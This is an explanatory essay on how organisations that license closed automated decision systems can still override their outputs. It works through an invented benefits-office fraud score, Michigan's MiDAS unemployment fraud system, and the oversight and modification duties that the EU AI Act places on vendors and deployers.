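# Human override of automated decisions when the deployer cannot change the model

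## Who controls which part of an automated decision

Benefits offices, banks and employers use software to help decide who receives a payment, a loan or a job interview. They often get this software from a supplier, which either licenses it to run on their own computers or runs it for them and returns a score for each case they send. Either way, the organisation is responsible for the decision, but the supplier controls the statistical model that produces the score. The organisation cannot retrain the model and usually cannot look inside it.

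Under laws on automated decisions in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Colorado and California, a person must be able to oversee the system, set aside its output in a particular case (an override), or reconsider the decision when the affected individual objects, depending on the law. How much that person can do depends on which parts of the decision the organisation controls, and the model is only one part.

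The vendor is the company that builds and supplies the system, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the affected person is the individual about whom the deployer decides. The term for the vendor is "provider" in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and "developer" in Colorado. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A deployer is any person, company or public body that uses a system under its own authority for more than private purposes. The Act gives affected people rights, but none of the article's 68 definitions covers them.

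### An invented benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year and licenses a fraud-scoring system from a vendor. The system's model gives higher scores to claims it rates as more likely to be fraudulent. The office can set the cut-off score above which it acts, but it cannot change the model. Of the 10,000 claimants, 1,000 have irregular earnings, for example from seasonal jobs or shifts that change from week to week, and the model misreads such earnings.

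The office is the deployer here and the claimants are the affected persons.

### From claim form to remedy

A claim passes through several stages before it is paid or refused. It starts as input data, which includes the form, the earnings records and anything else the system reads about the claimant. Some systems also fetch data from elsewhere. One of the Commission's examples of benefits software cross-references external databases, so the deployer of such a system may not have every input in its own files.

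The model is a mathematical function that turns input data into a score. Its weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, come from training on past cases. A cut-off then determines which claims the office acts on, and a separate rule determines what action it takes. That rule is easy to overlook, but it matters a great deal to the claimant. Two offices could license the same model and choose the same cut-off, yet one might ask a flagged claimant for a payslip while the other stops payments until an investigation ends.

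A reviewer then reads the file and confirms or dismisses the suspicion, or at least has the chance to. Finally, if the claimant objects and turns out to be right, the office provides a remedy, such as reversing the refusal, paying arrears or deleting a fraud marker from the record.

| Part | What the deployer normally controls | What normally stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The facts it records about each case | Which facts the model reads; the data used in training |
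| Model | Nothing | Weights, input features, training, new versions |
| Score | Whether to keep a record of it | Its scale and what it measures |
| Cut-off | Its level, if the system shows the score | Its level, if the system returns only a label such as "high risk" |
| Rule for action | What follows from a high or low score | Any action built into the software |
| Human decision | Who decides, with how much time and authority | What the screen shows the reviewer |
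| Remedy | Reconsideration, payment, correction of the record | Repair of the model |

Changing the cut-off does not change how the model ranks claims, though it can look like a control over the model. Raising it sends fewer claims to investigation and lowering it sends more. If the model ranks a seasonal worker above a fraudster, that order stays the same at every cut-off.

### Licensed copies and remote services

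Who controls what depends partly on how the model is delivered. A deployer that runs a licensed copy on its own computers can often choose when to install a new version, but one that uses the model over the internet generally cannot. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audits, layer by layer, the position of a regulated organisation that uses a model over the internet. The organisation has full control of its own case data but cannot see the data used to train the underlying model. It has no access to the weights or the architecture, and the vendor may update the model. The organisation can log what it sends and what comes back if it records the traffic at its own gateway and the contract allows it, but it has no access to what happens inside the system in between.

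The deployer cannot change a "fixed model", but the vendor can, even overnight. A reviewer who learned in spring where the system tends to go wrong may be working with a different model by autumn, with no change in the office's own procedures to signal it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises customers to keep a file on each vendor's legal status, published training summary and certifications, and to update it whenever the model version changes.

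The vendor may itself depend on a third company, because many newer systems are built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, that the vendor did not train. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes this chain in hiring: a model company gives documentation to the firm that builds the recruitment application, that firm gives the application and its instructions for use to a human resources department, and the department tells applicants what it decided and what part the system played. Information can be lost at each handover, and the firm that built the application may be no more able to retrain the model than the department is.

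*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) calls this arrangement "stacked delegation", in which an organisation hands part of its judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. A manager who delegates to an employee can change the incentives or the supervision if the work goes wrong, but a customer of a vendor-hosted model can do little more than adjust how it uses the recommendations. The argument concerns general-purpose models that give advice. A fraud score is much narrower, but the benefits office is in the same position with its vendor.

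### Why vendors keep the model closed

Commercial secrecy is the reason vendors give most openly. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes a marked shift in the public sector from building systems in-house to buying them from suppliers, who invoke trade secrets to shield their algorithms, training data and decision logic. Public agencies short of technical staff may see no alternative to buying, and then lack the expertise to evaluate what they have bought. Some never make a deliberate choice, because the AI feature was included in a subscription, a donation or a purchase too small to trigger a review. The AI Act does not abolish this secrecy, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) lists the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information among the Act's supply-chain rules.

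A second motive is to save money. A vendor with one model and many customers trains it once, tests it once and writes one set of documents. If it altered the model for one city, it would have a second product to maintain, and the next city would want its own version too. The benefits office's 1,000 misread claimants are a tenth of its caseload, but they may be a very small share of everyone the vendor's model scores.

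The law provides another motive, because it ties approval to a particular version of a system. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses discussed here, the vendor carries out the assessment itself, and outside bodies are involved mainly for biometric systems. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties, which few benefits offices would want even if the vendor gave them the model's weights. The definition does allow the vendor to plan for regular updates in advance, and a deployer should be able to adjust a cut-off without difficulty if the vendor designed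 and assessed it as an adjustable setting.

A closed model prevents the institution from making repairs, and *Fairness Theatre* argues that it also separates two kinds of knowledge. The vendor knows which features the model uses and what its designers optimised it for, while the institution knows the people it serves. According to the paper, the contract "ensures neither party's knowledge reaches the other's decisions." In the benefits office, for example, staff know that many honest claimants have uneven earnings, and the vendor knows how the model treats uneven earnings.

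"Ensures" is too strong as a general claim, though, because the parties can write a contract that does the opposite. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends clauses on known limitations, testing information, audit rights, and model updates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds explanations and logs good enough for the customer to meet its own legal duties. A city may not be able to get such terms from a large supplier. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* also notes that a contract can divide up tasks, information, and liability, but cannot change who is the provider and who is the deployer where the facts and the Act indicate otherwise.

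### High-risk systems and the EU timetable

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one; the Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers areas including biometrics, education, policing, border control and the courts. The entries most relevant here cover recruitment and the management of workers, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the use of AI by or for public authorities to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

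The Act includes benefits because people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that decides, according to *Recital 58* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page suggests that a benefits office's fraud score is high-risk under Annex III even if the score cannot itself refuse a claim and a member of staff looks at every flagged one. In the page's example, which is very close to the invented office, a system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud and a human case handler then assesses them. The Commission treats that system as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Annex III has an exception for detecting financial fraud, but it applies to the entry on credit scoring, not the one on public benefits. Software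 that only decides which official should handle a claim is outside the high-risk category. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler is also outside it, under an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, if the case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports.

These examples are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind a court. The Commission's classification guidelines, which contain similar examples, were still a draft when Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) announced them in *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

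None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include the benefits office's, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers both the design rules, such as the requirement in the European Commission's *Article 14* that people can effectively oversee the system, and the deployer's own duties under Article 26. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated that month.

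The date may be even later for systems already in use. If a vendor lawfully places the first unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties do not apply to that system until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a bank could install one in 2029 and still be exempt. Public authorities and their vendors must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which could give the benefits office more than two and a half extra years.

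The arrangement also gives vendors a reason not to fix a known fault. Retraining the model so that it processes irregular earnings correctly might count as a significant change of design, and the full set of duties, including conformity assessment, would then apply sooner. It is hard to say how often vendors will reason this way, because the Act's list of definitions does not include "significant change".

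### Data-protection law already applies

The benefits office still has legal duties today. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to organisations that process personal data, whether or not they use AI, and the Digital Omnibus does not change it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These can include refusing a benefit, a loan or a job application. Where the article permits such a decision based on a contract or consent, the affected person can demand human intervention and contest the result. The United Kingdom has its own version of these rules. The EU and UK rules bind the deployer even when the vendor holds the model and the explanation for the score.

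## Correcting an output and changing the model

The benefits office can pay a wrongly refused claimant without the vendor's help. It needs the vendor only to stop the model from making the same mistake again. The office also has ways to help more than one person without changing the model.

### Four levels of intervention

The office can reverse the decision in a single case, set a rule for a class of cases, suspend the system, or have the model changed.

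An override, in the ordinary sense, reverses a single case. A reviewer reads the file and disagrees with the flag, and the office pays the claim. Apart from the delay, the claimant gets the same result a better model would have given her. But the next claimant with the same pattern of earnings will get the same high score, unless the vendor collects corrections from its customers and retrains the model on them. Reversal also depends on somebody opening the file. If an honest claimant gives up instead of objecting, or if the system passes a fraudulent claim, nobody has a reason to review the decision.

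A class rule is a standing instruction for every case of a certain kind. The office might move the cut-off, send some claims to manual assessment whatever their score, or tell staff to ignore the score for those claims. The office is then deciding in advance to override a certain kind of output, which protects future claimants, including those who would never appeal. But someone has to identify the class first, and staff must be able to recognise the cases in it from the records they hold. Moving the cut-off for everyone is the least targeted option, because a higher cut-off spares honest claimants but also lets more fraud through. The vendor's other customers don't benefit unless the office tells them what it has done. Some adjustments can also count as a substantial modification under the AI Act.

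Suspending the system means the office stops using the scores and decides claims by other means. This prevents every new error the model would have caused, including kinds nobody has identified, so the office needs to know less about the errors than it would to write a class rule. The office also loses whatever the system did well. Claims it has already refused stay refused until someone reopens them, and other customers keep using the system.

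Staff can easily switch off a fraud score by no longer reading it, but it is harder to settle who may give that order and on what evidence. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice and that talk of a "kill switch" hides this. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where someone could have stopped the system but did not, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority in cases of economic and societal harm, and mostly technical capacity in cases of physical harm. The 80% may be too high as a general estimate, because incidents that staff stop early are less likely to become public.

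Perez also surveyed forty governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system in some circumstances, but an office that cannot change its model would struggle to decide when to resume, because any repaired version has to come from the vendor.

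Only changing the model alters the scores. Retraining can help claimants at every office that receives the new version, and it can reduce errors that nobody has reported. It does not reopen past decisions, and it can create new errors, because a model that treats irregular earnings more leniently may miss more fraud by people who have them.

### How many wrong flags stand

The invented office shows how much the level of intervention matters. Of its 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent. The system flags 600 claims, 120 fraudulent and 480 honest, and misses the other 80 frauds. Of the 480 wrongly flagged claims, 240 come from the 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings and 240 from the other 9,000. If fraud is equally common in both groups, the system wrongly flags about one in four honest irregular earners and about one in 37 of the other honest claimants. A flag leads to refusal unless someone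 reverses it. A wrong flag "stands" when an honest claimant is refused and nobody corrects the refusal.

**(a) Appeal only.** The office refuses every flagged claim and waits for objections. If 10% of the honest claimants appeal and 80% of those win, the office reverses about 38 refusals and about 442 wrong flags stand:

480 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) = 441.6

Fairer appeals would barely help. If every appellant won, 432 wrong flags would still stand, because 432 people never appealed.

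**(b) Review of every flag.** A reviewer checks each flagged claim before the office refuses it. If reviewers catch half of the wrong flags, the other 240 stand. That catch rate is an assumption, and reviewers who tend to defer to the score would catch fewer.

**(c) Review plus a class rule.** The office has noticed that the system does badly with irregular earners. When the system flags one of them, an assessor sets the score aside and decides on payslips and employers' records alone. If assessors wrongly refuse 5% of the honest claimants in this group, 12 of the group's 240 wrong flags stand. Reviewers still miss half of the 240 wrong flags on other claimants, so 132 stand in total.

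The office loses little by ignoring the score here, because a flag is weak evidence that an irregular earner has committed fraud. If the system catches fraud equally often in both groups, only 12 of the 252 irregular earners it flags are fraudulent (about 5%), compared with 108 of the 348 other flagged claimants (about 31%).

**(d) Model change plus review.** The vendor retrains the model so that it wrongly flags irregular earners no more often than anyone else. Wrong flags on irregular earners fall from 240 to about 27. Reviewers catch half of all wrong flags, as in (b), so about 133 remain.

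| Arrangement | Irregular earners | Other claimants | Wrong flags that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Appeal only | 221 | 221 | 442 |
| (b) Review of every flag | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| (c) Review plus class rule | 12 | 120 | 132 |
| (d) Model change plus review | 13 | 120 | 133 |

The class rule does as well as the model change, but only if the office has noticed the pattern. An office that has not noticed it stays at 240. One that has noticed it but can identify only half of the irregular earners from its records gets down to 186. A model change does not depend on this office noticing the pattern, because the vendor or another customer may find the fault.

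The totals also don't show how each approach affects claimants. Under the class rule, the system still flags 240 honest irregular earners, who have to produce payslips and wait for their money. After the model change, it flags about 27 of them, so about 213 people never come under suspicion, and reviewers read about 387 files instead of 600.

Doing both would gain little, since about 121 wrong flags would remain. Nearly all of them are for claimants with ordinary earnings, whom neither measure was meant to help. At that point the office would do better to improve its ordinary reviews.

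Arrangements (a) to (c) do not catch the 80 missed frauds, because each begins with a flag. The model change in (d) does not catch them either, since it corrects only false flags, but a vendor could retrain the model to catch more fraud. The office itself can use cruder methods, either lowering the cut-off, which would also flag more honest people, or checking a sample of the claims that the system passed.

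### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still say that the office has no real control. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A meaningful override must reach the cause of an error.
2. The cause lies in the model.
3. The deployer cannot reach the model.
4. Therefore the deployer's override is not meaningful.

The third premise is true of the invented office, which can ask the vendor for a repair but cannot make one.

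The model is only part of the cause of the wrong refusals. It produces the 240 wrong flags on irregular earners, but a flag leads to a wrong refusal only if the office treats the high score as a ground for refusing and the reviewer fails to catch the mistake. Otherwise the claimant gets paid. The step from (b) to (c) removes 108 wrong refusals without changing the model, so the model cannot be their only cause. The claim that the cause lies in the model fits the 80 missed frauds much better, because no later step in the office prompts anyone to look at them.

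Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. If an office refuses a seasonal worker's claim in March and pays it in April after a review, she has her money even though the cause of the error remains. It would be strange to tell her that the override was meaningless. Appeal courts similarly reverse judgments routinely without changing how the original judge decides cases.

Her colleague, whom the office refuses in May for the same reason, has a better complaint because the office learned nothing from the first case. "Meaningful" has two possible meanings here. If it means that a person can change this decision, the premise is false. If it means that the error stops recurring, reversing one case is not enough, but the class rule largely prevents recurrence without changing the model. Under that rule, 12 honest irregular earners are still refused, compared with 120 under review alone.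 The sceptic can fairly demand that someone prevent the error's effect, which is a weaker demand than correcting its cause.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions from philosophical work on "meaningful human control". One of them, tracking, helps to show where the argument goes wrong. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The fraud model fails this test for irregular earners, because its scores hardly depend on whether their earnings are honest. The office's decisions can pass it, provided an assessor has to look at the payslips. The test's result therefore depends on whether "the system" means the model alone or the whole procedure that ends in a payment or a refusal. The whole procedure seems the better thing to test, because the affected person has to live with its outcome.

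Baum and colleagues also separate reasons close to a single action from broader ones such as plans, values and institutional norms. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly at every moment and still fail the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. An office could also correct each file that someone brings to it and still fail in its commitment to treat seasonal workers fairly. For AI agents that carry out long tasks, the paper recommends setting rules before the agent acts, inspecting the results and revising the rules. A class rule has much the same form. The paper treats such rules as a complement to intervention in single cases, and the invented office needs both because its class rule deals with one pattern and reviewers have to find the remaining errors one at a time.

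The other condition, tracing, gives the sceptic more support. It requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. With a closed model, the people who understand the model work for the vendor and those who answer for the decision work for the office, so nobody may meet both requirements. The sceptic would have a stronger case by arguing that the deployer cannot know where the model fails, rather than that the deployer cannot change it. That is an empirical claim, which will be true of some offices and false of others. In the example, whether the office knows where the model fails accounts for the whole difference between 240 wrong refusals and 132.

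### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency could change the rules in its software, the access the sceptic thinks essential. It still made tens of thousands of fraud findings that it later reversed.

In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud by people who had drawn unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the software company FAST Enterprises built MiDAS under a 2011 contract by configuring its off-the-shelf product, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. The agency supplied the "logic trees", the branching rules that determined what counted as fraud, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them. MiDAS is therefore an imperfect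 example of a model that its deployer cannot change.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a person's benefits and the wages an employer had reported, it sent the person a questionnaire. People had 10 days to respond if they had opted for electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If they did not respond, the system recorded deliberate fraud. It also recorded fraud for certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. It had no programming to assess intent. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. One claimant faced a bill of $34,475, of which $28,380 was penalty. If people did not pay, MiDAS had their tax refunds intercepted, and the agency then garnished their wages.

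Some of the discrepancies came from income spreading, in which MiDAS divided a person's wages for a quarter evenly over 13 weeks. A dissenting judge explained the effect in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 federal appeals ruling available on FindLaw. If a woman draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March, income spreading assigns her $100 for every week of the quarter, so she appears to have been working in January while she claimed benefits. The majority ruled for two agency supervisors on grounds of immunity but agreed that income spreading made no sense. The fault closely resembles the one in the invented office, where the system also goes wrong with people whose earnings are uneven.

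The agency's parent body later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The review reversed 85% of the findings in the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had resolved on its own, and 44% in the 22,589 cases that MiDAS had started and an investigator had then taken up. The 93% figure in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier, partial review.

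The difference between 85% and 44% does not measure what the investigators contributed. They did not receive cases at random, so they may have received the ones in which fraud was more likely. The state was also checking its own work. Some people still owed money after a reversal, because in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

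Still, 44% is a high rate for cases that staff had handled. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes such cases as involving both agency staff and contact with the claimant. A few months later, the agency published an interim count in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The other reversals amount to about 13% of the cases reviewed.

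Staff had not corrected the averaging because they worked from the same rules as the software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, agency employees could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the software's logic trees. CSG had recommended that examiners review the system's proposed decisions and that they need a manager's approval if they disagreed. The invented office would get a similar result if it told its assessors to set the score aside and then gave them a manual that averaged everyone's earnings. When the agency reviewed its old findings, it used what amounts to a class rule, reversing any finding that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

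Appeals did little to contain the damage because few people appealed. Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them and had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). But people appealed only 4,955 of the findings from the period and did not appeal the other 62,784. That appeal rate of about 7% is lower than the 10% in the invented example.

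The same federal court's 2021 summary judgment ruling, also titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, records that the agency's director could approve changes to the system. It also cites testimony from an attorney who ran the agency's policy unit that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees, without effect. He was a defendant at the time, so he had a reason to say so. The automatic fraud decisions ran for 22 months, until the director had them switched off in August 2015 after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often.

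Switching off the automatic fraud findings did not help people who already had a fraud finding against them. The agency had to review the old cases, which took until August 2017, and it began refunding more than $20.8 million. The rest of MiDAS stayed in use. The agency announced a replacement in *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022), and Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reported its full launch on 9 November 2026, more than eleven years after the automatic fraud findings stopped.

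## What the EU AI Act requires of vendor and deployer

MiDAS could record fraud and demand repayment without any staff member agreeing. The AI Act addresses that danger through Article 14, which obliges the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26, which obliges the deployer to appoint people fit to oversee it. Under Article 25, a deployer that alters the system may also have to take on the vendor's duties.

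### Oversight as a design duty

A vendor must comply with Article 14 before it supplies a high-risk system. The European Commission's consolidated text requires the system's design, including its interface, to let people oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements.

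The vendor has to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A vendor can easily foresee that a busy caseworker will refuse flagged claims without opening the file, so it could hardly defend a design that encourages this by pointing to the manual's instruction to read the file.

To provide for oversight, the vendor can build a measure into the system, where that is technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the benefits office's fraud score, a built-in measure might be a screen that hides the score until the reviewer has looked at the payslips. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a second person rereads every tenth confirmed flag. The vendor must choose the measures before it supplies the system. They must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but a vendor with hundreds of customers may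 know little about each customer's context.

### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the vendor must enable the deployer's overseers to do. The table shows what a reviewer in the benefits office would need for each ability.

| Ability | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies | The vendor's account of where the score is unreliable; a record of past scores and of how those claims turned out |
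| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs (automation bias) | Training, and an interface that does not encourage reviewers to agree by default |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 80 means; any available tool that shows which facts raised it |
| (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority to pay a flagged claim, and a working procedure for doing it |
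| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | A way to halt scoring, and a plan for the claims already flagged |

A reviewer can use everything in the right-hand column without the model's weights or code, though the vendor may need the model to produce some of it, such as the tool that explains a score. A deployer therefore can't use Article 14 to demand that the vendor disclose the weights or code, and the vendor can't use the model being closed as an excuse for supplying a system nobody can override. Ability (a) depends most on what the vendor chooses to disclose, which Article 13 governs.

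Under (d), a reviewer may decide "not to use" the system for a claim, or may use it and then "disregard, override or reverse the output". The Act does not define these verbs. On an ordinary reading, a reviewer disregards a score by deciding without it, overrides it by deciding against it, and reverses it by undoing something it has already caused, such as a stopped payment. The power to reverse matters most where the software acts before anyone reads the file, as MiDAS did.

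The stop procedure in (e) must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". That phrase is easier to apply to a machine with moving parts than to benefits. Suppose the office halts the fraud score while 40 flagged claimants are waiting for an investigation and the software has frozen their payments. If the payments stay frozen, the system still affects those 40 people after it has stopped. A safe state for them would presumably mean resuming ordinary processing. With a remote service, the stop button only needs to cut off the office's own use.

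The vendor must enable all five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves open how much of each ability a given system needs, and arguably whether some systems need all five. A vendor might say that a stop button adds little to a tool that scores one batch of claims a night. It would be much harder to argue that an override is disproportionate when a wrong score can cost someone their income. The qualification is also subject to the general rule that people must be able to oversee the system effectively, which has no such qualification. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat effectiveness as the legal standard and reject the view that a vendor need only supply information about over-reliance, whether or not that information works.

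Article 14(5) adds a required procedure for remote biometric identification systems. When such a system matches a face to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so it may be missing in some of the places where a false match does the most harm. The rule does not cover the benefits office's fraud score, and the Act does not specify how many people must look at a flag.

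### The deployer's side

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow the vendor's instructions for use when they operate a high-risk system. A measure that the vendor identified under Article 14 therefore becomes binding on the deployer when it is included in those instructions. For example, if the instructions for the fraud score tell the office to have a second person reread every tenth confirmed flag, the office has to arrange it.

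Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define these terms. Authority is the easiest to test, because a reviewer either can or cannot pay a flagged claim. The consultants on MiDAS recommended requiring examiners to get a manager's approval before disagreeing with the system. An office with that rule would have trouble presenting the examiner as its overseer, since she could not overrule the system on her own. It could name the manager instead, but the manager would then need the training and enough time to read the files. "Support" presumably includes time, access to the evidence and protection from supervisors who count overrides as lost productivity.

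Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures the vendor has indicated. The vendor can call for a second reader, but the office chooses that person and arranges the work. Under the same paragraph, the duties to follow the instructions and to assign overseers do not affect the deployer's other obligations under EU or national law, so an office cannot defend an unlawful refusal by showing that it followed the vendor's instructions.

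Finally, to the extent that a deployer controls input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If the fraud system accepts either weekly or quarterly earnings and the office sends quarterly totals because they are easier to export, the office is responsible for the effect on seasonal workers. If the vendor built the system to accept only quarterly totals, the office controls whether the total is correct but not the loss of detail. The word "representative" fits a large dataset better than one person's file, and the provision does not explain how a deployer that submits claims one at a time should apply it.

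### When the instructions provide no way to override

Suppose the vendor's software sends a stop-payment order to the city's payment system whenever a score exceeds 80. The instructions for use describe no way to cancel the order. If a reviewer believes the claimant, the reviewer can only type a comment into the file.

Assuming the high-risk duties apply to the system, the vendor has broken Article 14. It could have complied by building an override into the software or identifying a procedure for the deployer to follow, but it did neither. The vendor's breach does not excuse the office from its own duty as deployer to assign oversight to someone with authority. Nothing in Article 26 makes that duty depend on the quality of the instructions.

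If the instructions simply do not mention an override, the office can create one outside the software, for instance by having its finance department pay the claim by hand. The city does not need the AI Act's permission to pay what it owes. The freedom in Article 26(3) concerns measures "indicated by the provider", and the vendor indicated none here, but that paragraph only confirms that the Act does not restrict an existing freedom.

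If the instructions instead forbid manual payment while a flag is active, the office's duty to follow them conflicts with the claimant's rights under benefits law, and perhaps with the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 26(3) gives priority to the office's obligations under those laws, so the office should pay and tell the vendor that its instructions are defective.

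In the worst case, the software controls the only route to payment. The office can then appoint a reviewer and write "authority" in her job description, but she has none. The Act does not explicitly prohibit a deployer from using such a system, but Article 26(2) seems to do so implicitly, because the office cannot comply with it while using the system.

Having the office's technicians add the missing button to the software could be risky, because a deployer that alters a high-risk system can become its provider.

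### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25, as reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act's consolidated text of July 2026, lists three circumstances in which a deployer takes on the provider's obligations. The first is putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, the second is making a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk, and the third is changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A city that rebrands the licensed fraud software as its own could meet the first condition without changing the code, although the parties' contract may allocate the obligations differently in that case.

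The new provider must have a quality management system, keep technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment, register it and correct it if it does not comply. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Trade secrets remain protected.

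Oddly, this would entitle an office with a closed model to more information about the system's failures after modifying the system than it had while only using it. Few offices could use that entitlement, because they would also have to show that a model they cannot retrain meets the Act's requirements.

Most of the difficult cases depend on whether a change to the AI system is a substantial modification, meaning one that the vendor did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the vendor determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

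*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the concept of substantial modification to EU product-safety law. The test in the Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law is whether a change alters a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and whether it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they leave compliance unaffected. The override button the technicians want to add would literally "affect" compliance, but it would improve compliance and lower the risk, so there is a good argument under the Blue Guide's test that the change is not substantial. Until an authority or a court accepts that argument, it is safer to ask the vendor to add the button.

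### Five changes

The Act's text gives a direct answer for only some of the changes a deployer might want to make.

| Change | What the text settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the cut-off | Not substantial if the vendor's assessment foresaw the new setting | Settings outside the foreseen range |
| Adding a manual rule for caseworkers | No express answer, but the software stays the same | Whether a new oversight arrangement can count as a change to the system |
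| Writing a new prompt | Not substantial if the vendor's assessment foresaw it | Prompts that add capabilities or shift the pattern of errors |
| Fine-tuning the model | Not substantial if the vendor's assessment foresaw it | How much change in accuracy affects compliance |
| Using the system for a new purpose | The deployer becomes the provider if a system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk | How far a deployer can widen a use within one listed category |

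Schnurr gives the example of a retailer whose human resources department uses the vendor's configuration screen to lower the cut-off for its shortlist and change how much each criterion counts. The system's risk profile may shift even though nobody has altered the code or the training data. But if the benefits office's vendor tested the fraud score at cut-offs from 70 to 90, the office can raise the cut-off from 80 to 85 without concern. Lowering it to 50 might flag several times as many honest people, with error rates the vendor never examined. The vendor could prevent this by limiting the slider to the range it tested.

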